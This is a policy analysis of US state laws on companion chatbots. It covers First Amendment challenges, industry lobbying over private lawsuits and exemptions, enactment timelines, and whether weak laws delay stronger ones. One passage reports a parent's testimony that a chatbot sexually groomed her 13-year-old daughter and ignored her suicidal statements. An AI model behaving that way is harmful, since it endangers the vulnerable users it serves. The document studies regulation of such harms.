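The best-known ruling on whether chatbot output is speech came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the suit over Sewell Setzer's death. Character.AI asked federal judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. On 21 May 2025 she wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech at that stage, because the company had not explained why words that a language model strings together should count. She also let product liability claims go forward where they concerned the app's design and not the ideas expressed in it.

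This ruling is weaker support for chatbot laws than their supporters sometimes suggest. Conway declined to accept the company's argument early in the case but did not reject it for good, and she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech. Her decision doesn't bind other judges. It also concerned a family's claim for damages, whereas a court reviewing a statute would decide whether the state may impose a rule on everyone. The case settled in January 2026, before an appeals court could review the question.

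### NetChoice's case against Minnesota's bill

NetChoice (2026) set out the industry's constitutional argument in a letter of 24 April to a Minnesota Senate committee about SF 4997. The bill would have barred chatbots from giving "substantive" advice that a human would need a professional license to give. It would also have required operators to lock users out for 72 hours after they expressed thoughts of self-harm, and it would have allowed private suits. Minnesota has not since enacted a chatbot safety law.

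NetChoice had a strong argument about professional advice, because a rule against explaining a tenant's rights or a drug's side effects restricts useful information based on its subject. NetChoice also complained in its letter that the bill does not define "substantive". Hawaii's law is easier to defend because it only stops an operator from presenting a companion as professional mental health care, and states have wide power to ban misleading commercial claims.

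The letter also raises a good practical objection to the three-day lockout, which could leave a person in crisis without something they found calming. Users who learn about the rule may also stop mentioning self-harm. This objection concerns safety more than speech, but it would help NetChoice in court if a judge asked whether a gentler rule would work.

Other parts of NetChoice's argument are weaker. It wrote that courts have "consistently held" that the First Amendment protects information that reaches people through technology, but did not mention *Garcia*. It also objected that operators would have to monitor conversations to detect self-harm, but some of its members already do this. Google, for example, told Hawaii's legislature that its crisis protocol covers users of any age.

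NetChoice also faulted the bill for not letting companies rely on disclaimers, which it called "widely accepted" and less restrictive. Seven months later it sued New York over mandatory warning labels on social media. A company can consistently favor disclaimers it writes itself and oppose ones the state dictates. But if legislators follow NetChoice's argument and replace a content rule with a warning, NetChoice may still sue.

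### The lawsuits so far

As of early December 2026, no company or trade association appears to have sued over a companion chatbot law, but suits over related laws are common. In July Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued over Minnesota's ban on tools that create fake nude images, according to ABC News' *Musk's xAI sues Minn. over first-in-the-nation law banning 'nudification' technology* (2026). In November NetChoice challenged New York's SAFE for Kids Act, and Dickerson's *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws* (2026) reports that it also sued Vermont.

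The industry may not have challenged chatbot laws because the ones in force are mild. CCIA came to accept SB 243, and OpenAI supported SB 1119. Companies may also hesitate to challenge a law named after a teenager who died. But most of the laws have not taken effect, so it is too early to conclude that they are safe from challenge. New York's S9051B, which bans features outright, is a likely first target once it takes effect in January, because NetChoice is already suing the state.

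### Which duties are most exposed

Of the duties these laws impose, telling users that a chatbot is AI is the least likely to be struck down in court. Since 1985, the Supreme Court has given states room to make businesses disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information. A notice that the user is talking to AI fits that description, and so does a hotline number.

Warnings about harm are legally riskier than AI notices. *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) calls New York's social media warning labels "state-scripted", and NetChoice argues that they force companies "to speak the state's preferred message", according to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*. A court has blocked a similar Colorado measure. SB 243's statement that companion chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors" looks more like these labels than like an AI notice, though it is milder.

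Session limits, notification settings and bans on variable rewards fall somewhere in the middle. A state can argue that they regulate how a product works, regardless of what the chatbot says. In September 2025 the federal appeals court that covers California let the state enforce most of a law limiting personalized feeds for minors, which should help SB 1119's time limits. The same court had blocked a different California law in 2024 because it made companies assess whether children might see harmful content on their services. SB 1119's risk assessments could face the same objection. A requirement to report only the number of crisis referrals should be easier to defend.

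Age checks look legally safer than they did two years ago. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to verify age. A year later the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, sided with Ohio on a law restricting minors' use of social media. Masnick and Gellis, who write for the technology site Techdirt, see this as proof that age verification is spreading far beyond pornography. But the Texas ruling depended on the state's power to keep sexual material from minors, and most chatbot conversations are not sexual. The GUARD Act's requirement that every adult prove their age before using a companion chatbot is therefore harder to defend than Colorado's duty to estimate ages.

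Content limits are the most vulnerable to legal challenge, though some much more than others. States can restrict sexual material for minors if they define it carefully. They have less freedom to restrict romance, flattery and claims of sentience, and Hawaii's attorney general saw constitutional problems with such limits. New York's ban on presenting anything to a minor as the chatbot's personal opinion may be the hardest to defend, since it could cover a comment on a school essay.

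Courts could strike down even rules about suicide. In 2014 Minnesota's highest court struck down the parts of a criminal law that banned advising or encouraging suicide, while upholding the ban on assisting it. The defendant had urged people he met online to kill themselves. Because both victims were adults and the speaker was human, a court could treat a chatbot law that protects children differently. But Washington's law also covers neutral descriptions of self-harm methods, and part of it applies to adults.

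A successful challenge would rarely void a whole statute, because courts can usually strike one clause and leave the rest. New York, for example, could lose its ban on opinions but keep its age assurance requirement.

### Do these threats win concessions for companies?

Sponsors may plausibly accept company amendments because they fear a lawsuit or a federal override, but there is only limited public evidence for this. No sponsor of an enacted chatbot law appears to have said publicly that they took a company's wording for this reason.

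Virginia comes closest to a deal with the companies over preemption, since Delegate Maldonado defended HB 635 by pointing to the executive order's exceptions. But the result was a delay and a study, with no deal. Allmann of JCOTS suspects that the order sank the state's AI bills. If so, the threat of preemption stopped them without anyone negotiating a preemption clause.

In Hawaii, fear of a lawsuit did change the bill's text, but the state's attorney general gave the warning, not Google. In California, Senator Padilla said he worried about a veto of SB 243, a much more immediate danger than a court case.

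The clearest statement that lawsuits affect drafting comes from Congress, where committee staff told Axios that they want the CHATBOT Act to survive First Amendment challenges. Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* also reports that AI companies had seen the bill and that the staff expected to make changes. It does not show that the companies' access led to the staff's legal caution, or the reverse.

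Another test of the claim is whether the amendments companies want would make a law more likely to survive in court. Several would not. Requiring a notice every three hours instead of every hour hardly makes a law more constitutional, and capping penalties does not make a vague rule clear. But limiting a law to minors, defining "sexually explicit" more precisely, or narrowing the definition of a companion would help.

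The embedded-feature exemption might even make a law easier to attack. The Supreme Court struck down California's video game law partly because the state had left other violent media alone, which cast doubt on whether it was really pursuing its stated goal. A company could make the same argument against a law that restricts a flirtatious character in a standalone app but not in a messaging app. A sponsor who hears that an amendment will keep the bill out of court can ask the state attorney general's office whether that is true.

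## Does company involvement weaken protection or speed it up?

Cynthia Montoya testified against Colorado's chatbot bill at a 2026 hearing. Her daughter, Juliana Peralta, had died by suicide at 13. Montoya says a chatbot groomed Juliana sexually and did nothing when she mentioned suicidal thoughts. An advocate who testified alongside Montoya, and who writes as slowtechrevolution, called the bill "worse than doing nothing" in *When “Child Safety” Protects Big Tech Instead*. The advocate says a tearful committee member told the two women that the bill was the best legislators could do and that they had to pass something now.

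Whether that legislator was right depends on how much protection the companies' involvement had cost, and on what would have passed without it.

### How companies could weaken the laws

The embedded-feature exemption most benefits companies that already own popular apps. A start-up with one companion app has no other product to embed it in, so the exemption can leave a large company with fewer duties than a small competitor. The argument for exempting minor features, such as a tool for drafting emails, supports Colorado's narrower exemption but not Nebraska's.

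Critics also object to leaving enforcement to attorneys general. The Nexus of Privacy urged Washington's legislators to keep private suits, arguing that companies currently face no negative consequences for manipulative design (*HB 2225 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony, followup email, and thoughts on amendments*). A member of the state attorney general's staff told a committee that the office can bring only public-interest cases under the Consumer Protection Act, according to Citizen Portal's automated summary, *Washington committee hears experts and students on bill* (2026).

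TechNet, an industry group, asked Rhode Island legislators to remove private suits from SB 2195. It said the suits would encourage costly litigation over "disputed causation and technical compliance" and divert money from safety. The concern about causation is fair, since it is difficult to prove that a chatbot caused a suicide. TechNet's objection about technical compliance is weaker because, by its own description, the bill let people sue only over physical injury from self-harm, or physical or financial harm caused by someone else, and not merely over a missed notice.

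Vague standards are another worry. Montoya asked Governor Polis to veto Colorado's bill because she thought "technically feasible" deferred too much to companies, according to the Miami Herald's *New Colorado law limits AI chatbot interactions with kids*. slowtechrevolution recalls that when a senator at the hearing asked a technology lobbyist who would set the standard, the lobbyist said that the industry would and that no standard existed yet. Under the Colorado attorney general's draft rules, the state would judge feasibility. If the final rules keep that provision, it would resolve much of Montoya's objection.

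A weak law can also become the standard that lobbyists cite elsewhere. Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media told Tech Policy Press that a law passed in California "becomes the law of the United States". Oregon's bill originally required more frequent notices than other states did. TechNet raised concerns about this, and legislators changed the bill to match the other states, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Oregon looks to regulate AI chatbots* (2026). The Senate committee adopted its amendment ten days after the bill was introduced.

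But copying can also spread protections. Washington's legislators modeled their bill on California's law, as Sanford (2026) reports in *Washington lawmakers move forward with guardrails on AI detection, chatbots*. They went further by adding hourly notices for minors and a list of eight manipulative techniques that operators must take reasonable measures to prohibit.

The most serious charge is that a weak law ends the effort to pass a stronger one. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance told Transformer that legislators would feel "like they did their job" while children remained unprotected. Slowtechrevolution has heard lawmakers promise to strengthen a bill next session, then say in that session that they cannot return to the subject for a few years.

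### How companies could bring protection sooner

Senator Padilla defended the concessions in California's SB 243 by saying he wanted "something that's operational and something that can be in place this January". Senator Iman Jodeh likewise called Colorado's law a "first step". On this view, passing a modest crisis protocol this year may help more children than pursuing a strict bill that repeatedly fails to pass.

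Companies also know things that legislators need to know. Senator Lisa Reynolds, the pediatrician who championed Oregon's bill, consulted TechNet as well as a suicide hotline. TechNet's Rose Feliciano said she was working with companies on "clear definitions and clear requirements".

In *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, Gondwe (2026) argues that legislators can use what companies know without letting them choose the rules. The article is about a national policy paper Google published in June. In that paper, Google supports protecting children from manipulative chatbots but says common AI systems generally need no new regulatory system, since lawmakers can update existing laws. Gondwe accepts that Google has real expertise but objects to letting it define which harms deserve attention. The companies' knowledge may also be limited. Senator Lisa Wellman,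 who worked for Apple before sponsoring Washington's Senate bill, doubts that developers clearly understand what their own products can do.

Industry advice can make a rule easier to build into a product. The Reason Foundation asked for "clearly defined, testable, and objective requirements" in *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026). In a January letter on the Senate bill, CCIA (2026) objected that one section relied on a subjective "reasonable person" standard. The same section of the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), the version that became law, has no such test. It requires an AI notice for every user, which is both clearer and stricter.

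CCIA had also objected to defining "operator" to include anyone who "develops" a companion chatbot, and the final law omits that word. The omission helps companies like OpenAI when another business builds a companion on their models. CCIA may not have caused either change, but they show that a request for clarity can lead to a stronger clause or a narrower one.

The rules that are easiest to test may not be the most useful. An hourly notice is easy to test, but the evidence that such notices help is weak. A ban on chatbots making a child feel guilty for leaving is harder to test but may matter more.

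So far, the state laws mostly differ in strictness rather than conflicting with each other. For example, a company that shows an hourly notice in every state also satisfies the three-hour rules. CCIA's Aodhan Downey told Sanford that it would be "an impossible place to be" if complying with one state's law meant breaking another's. Such a conflict would be a strong argument for shared wording.

Supporters of cooperation also expect it to reduce legal challenges to the laws. There is no sign of that benefit yet, because companies don't appear to have challenged any companion chatbot law, even the ones they disliked.

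### The laws sorted by company position

The table covers six enacted laws for which a company or industry position is on record. It excludes California's SB 1119 because SB 1119 revises an earlier law.

| Law | Company position | Embedded-feature exemption | Private suits | When duties towards minors apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nebraska LB 525 | Support from Google and local business groups | Yes | No | Actual knowledge or reasonable certainty |
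| Hawaii Act 248 | Support from Google; opposition from CCIA and NetChoice | No | No | Actual knowledge or reasonable certainty |
| Colorado HB26-1263 | Industry support reported in March, no company named | Yes, with limits | No | Operator must estimate ages |
| Oregon SB 1546 | TechNet "largely supportive" | No | Yes | Operator knows or has reason to believe |
| Washington HB 2225 | Formally neutral, with objections to enforcement | No | Yes | Operator knows, or chatbot is aimed at minors |
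| California SB 243 | Opposition at first, then divided | No | Yes | Operator knows |

There is less evidence about the other six states with companion chatbot laws. TechNet asked for changes in Rhode Island. Company positions in Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa and New York are unknown, though companies may well have lobbied there too.

The three laws that Google or the wider industry supported do not allow private suits, while the other three do. Party control does not fully explain this split, because Democrats control Hawaii and Colorado as well as California, Oregon and Washington.

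Nebraska's, Hawaii's and Colorado's bills all began with the shared text on conversational AI services, which left enforcement to the state. Companies may have supported these bills because they already lacked the clause companies disliked, which lets individuals sue. Their support therefore does not show that they had the clause removed. New York's 2025 law also relies on the attorney general for enforcement, although no company is on record as supporting it.

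Companies' positions on a bill do not predict its knowledge standard. Opponents of SB 243 wanted a weaker bill, but the standard it ended up with is still easy for companies to meet. Colorado's bill reportedly had industry support in March, but the final law requires companies to estimate users' ages. Ben, the hypothetical 15-year-old who claims to be 21, would probably be protected as a minor in Colorado and Oregon, but in Washington he might get no such protection on a general-purpose assistant.

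Penalty caps are rarer. Nebraska's law has one, while Oregon's, Washington's and Colorado's laws and SB 243 do not.

The bills Google supported also covered more kinds of chatbots, an advantage critics seldom mention. Eichen and Leong (2026) find in *Chatbot laws* that Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska regulate the widest range of chatbots. Nebraska's law covers the ChatGPT app whether or not it acts as a companion, while Oregon's uses New York's narrower definition.

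If a teenager told ChatGPT that she wanted to die and got no referral, Nebraska's attorney general could examine OpenAI's crisis protocol, but her family could not sue under the state's chatbot law. In Oregon, the family could sue, but OpenAI could argue that the law doesn't cover ChatGPT because it is not a companion.

### Washington and Oregon

Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition told Hawaii's legislature that technology companies were neutral on private lawsuits in the three West Coast states. If that is true, lawmakers elsewhere could reasonably treat the industry's objections to them as a bargaining position.

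Oregon's record fits his claim best. Nobody publicly testified against the bill, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Oregon Legislature Passes Bill Regulating Consumer-Facing Interactive AI* (2026), and TechNet's public concern was about notices. But companies that said nothing publicly about a clause did not necessarily accept it, and they may have raised concerns about it privately.

In Washington, the associations were neutral on the bill but raised concerns about how it would be enforced. CCIA registered its position as "Other" but argued that enforcement through the Consumer Protection Act "amplifies legal risk". Downey told Sanford that private suits would bring liability that developers "probably aren't comfortable with". Citizen Portal reported that Feliciano, who represents TechNet in both states, said the group would not oppose Washington's bill but that its members had concerns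 about private suits. California fits the claim even less well, because the American Innovators Network objected to the right to sue in SB 243.

Oregon and Washington also have different rules for private lawsuits. The Oregon Legislative Assembly let people sue over lost money or property or any "other injury in fact" and recover their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Washington's law sets no fixed sum (LexBlog, 2026). People there must sue under the Consumer Protection Act, which lets them seek a court order, actual damages and legal fees (Mayer Brown, 2026).

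That act covers injury to a person's "business or property", and Washington's Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that this excludes damages for personal injury. A family whose child was physically hurt could therefore recover damages more easily under Oregon's chatbot law than under Washington's. But Oregon's law doesn't provide for attorney general enforcement, as Miller Nash points out, so it will be enforced only if injured users sue.

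Trade associations objected more openly to Washington's right to sue, although it is the weaker one. One likely reason is that suits there enforce broader duties. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison Chart Chatbot Laws* (2026) calls Washington's law the most prescriptive of the three West Coast laws and Oregon's definition the narrowest. Companies may worry less about lawsuits when a law covers fewer of their products.

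Oregon's legislators kept the provision for private lawsuits but softened other parts of the bill. They replaced flat bans on certain human-like statements to minors with a duty to take reasonable steps, according to the Oregon Legislative Assembly. Operators must now post their annual reports online instead of sending them to the state health authority, which may make the reports easier for parents to find. TechNet is on record as seeking only the change to notices.

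The votes suggest that allowing private suits did not put either bill in much danger. Oregon's Senate first passed its bill 26–1, and the House passed it 52–0. Washington's bill passed 43–5 in the Senate and 74–21 in the House. But Washington's bill had unusually strong backing because Governor Bob Ferguson had requested it and made it one of his priorities. A sponsor without a governor's help might have had to give up more.

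### Did company support make the laws faster?

The next table shows how long each bill took to be signed and how long it took to take effect. Users gain nothing from most of a law's duties until they take effect. For Nebraska, the count starts with LB 1185, the original chatbot bill.

| Law | Introduced | Signed | Days to signature | Main duties start | Days from introduction to duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
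| Oregon SB 1546 | 2 February 2026 | 31 March 2026 | 57 | 1 January 2027 | 333 |
| Washington HB 2225 | 31 December 2025 | 24 March 2026 | 83 | 1 January 2027 | 366 |
| Nebraska LB 525 | 21 January 2026 | 14 April 2026 | 83 | 1 July 2027 | 526 |
| Colorado HB26-1263 | 19 February 2026 | 29 May 2026 | 99 | 1 January 2027 | 316 |
| Hawaii Act 248 | 23 January 2026 | 14 July 2026 | 172 | 14 July 2026 | 172 |
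| California SB 1119 | 17 February 2026 | 10 September 2026 | 205 | 1 July 2027 | 499 |
| California SB 243 | January 2025 | 13 October 2025 | More than 250 | 1 January 2026 | At least 335 |

The Oregon dates come from FastDemocracy's *Relating to artificial intelligence companions* (2026). Bill Sponsor, a bill-tracking site, lists Washington's first action before the 2026 session opened, so the Washington count includes some days when legislators were not meeting. Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots* (2025) gives only the month for SB 243.

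Nebraska's and Washington's bills took the same amount of time to become law, although Google supported Nebraska's, which doesn't allow private suits, while Washington's allows them and drew objections from the industry. Nebraska's duties start on 1 July 2027, six months after Washington's. Idaho's law, which is close to the same shared text, takes effect on the same day as Nebraska's, according to WashU Law.

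The two longest waits between a bill's introduction and its duties taking effect were for Nebraska's law, which Google clearly supported, and SB 1119, which OpenAI clearly supported. The shortest was in Hawaii, where Google supported the bill but asked for a year to prepare, and legislators refused. These figures do not support the claim that company cooperation brings basic duties into force sooner. Companies have an obvious reason to ask for preparation time, and supporting a bill gives them a better chance of getting it.

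Still, the numbers do not prove that support slowed any bill, because legislative calendars explain much of the time to signature. Oregon's legislature can meet for only 35 days in an even-numbered year, and Washington's for 60, so a bill there either passes quickly or fails. California's legislature meets until the end of August. Hawaii's bill cleared the legislature after 103 days and then waited 69 more for the governor.

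Complex requirements also take operators longer to meet. An operator can add a notice in weeks, but SB 1119 also requires time limits, linked parent accounts and protective default settings. A stricter law may be worth a longer wait. Nebraska's later start is harder to justify on these grounds, because its duties are no more demanding than Washington's.

### The stricter bills that failed

A fair test also has to count the stricter bills that companies opposed. The best-documented example is California's AB 1064, which Newsom vetoed. Tech Policy Press' *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* reports that TechNet publicly thanked him for the veto. Virginia's HB 635 is another example. The industry got the result it wanted in both states, but lobbying was not the only possible cause.

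Nebraska's LB 1083, which CCIA and Tech Nebraska opposed, is not on WashU Law's list of enacted AI safety laws. Industry opposition may have hurt its chances, but Axios's *Scoop* (2026) reports that White House officials were also pressing lawmakers in Nebraska and Tennessee to change Republican-led AI bills. Some sources described this as pressure to weaken or abandon the bills. The White House's influence is hard to separate from the industry's when both want a less strict bill.

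Other strict bills failed without any documented company role. The Future of Privacy Forum lists Maryland's HB 952, which would have required hourly AI notices for everyone, and Oklahoma's SB 1521, which would have required them every half hour for minors. Republicans sponsored both bills, and each passed one chamber before stalling.

A bill's failure is a poor measure of lobbying because most chatbot bills fail, and a strict bill can die simply from lack of time or attention. Company support doesn't guarantee that a bill becomes law. Arizona's HB 2311 had company support but was vetoed.

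### Do legislators come back to a weak law?

Whether passing a weak law is better than holding out for a strict one depends heavily on what legislators do next. Suppose a weak law gives children 40% of the protection of a strict one, a strict bill has a 30% chance of passing each year, and passing the weak law would end the effort to pass a strict one. In the first year, holding out gives an expected 30% of the strict law's protection, which is worse than the weak law. But the chance that the strict bill has passed rises to 51% by the second year and about 66% by the third, so holding out soon becomes the better choice.

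If legislators keep trying at the same rate whether or not a weak law passes, the weak law is always better because it protects some children in the meantime. The numbers are invented, but they show why slowtechrevolution's claim that legislators do not return to the issue matters so much.

California is the clearest counterexample. Newsom signed SB 1119, a much stricter law, 332 days after SB 243. OpenAI supported SB 1119, although Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan had accused the company of lobbying against child safety legislation in 2025. New York also followed its modest 2025 law with a much stricter one in October 2026.

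The other three states that passed chatbot laws in 2025 fit the critics' prediction better. Utah's HB 438 and Maine's LD 2162 would have added duties, but the Future of Privacy Forum lists both as inactive. New Hampshire does not appear to have tried to strengthen its law. In all, two of the five states strengthened their rules within about a year and a half.

California and New York may not be representative of other states. Both have well-staffed legislatures, and in California, Newsom's promise of another bill and the threat of a ballot measure added unusual pressure. Advocates in Nebraska or Idaho may not have that kind of leverage.

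Legislators can also narrow a strict law after passing it, as Colorado's did with the state's 2024 AI Act.

### What would have passed otherwise?

Nobody can know what Nebraska's legislature would have done in 2026 without Google's involvement. LB 1185 might have died in committee, leaving children with no chatbot law. Legislators might instead have passed LB 1083 or added a few stricter clauses to LB 1185. The first possibility would mean that Google's involvement helped protect children, while the other two would mean that it weakened their protection. The enacted text is consistent with all three.

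Other states partly make up for the missing evidence. Georgia's legislators started from nearly the same text as Nebraska's, tightened its exemptions, penalties and knowledge standard, and still passed the bill. Republicans control Georgia's legislature and hold most seats in Nebraska's officially nonpartisan one, so party alone does not explain the difference. Oregon and Washington passed laws that allow private lawsuits. Each of the main concessions in Nebraska's law was therefore unnecessary for passing a bill in at least one other state.

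They may still have been necessary in Nebraska, where a sponsor could not rely on Governor Ferguson's support or Oregon's lack of public opponents. Georgia's final law also covers only companion chatbots, so its legislators may have gained stricter terms by regulating fewer products. With so few laws to compare, one more state could change the pattern.

Nebraska's final vote doesn't settle the question either. All 49 senators voted for LB 525, so it could have lost many votes and still passed. But the bill also contained the governor's farm-data law, and the chatbot section may have had no opponents because it required so little of the companies.
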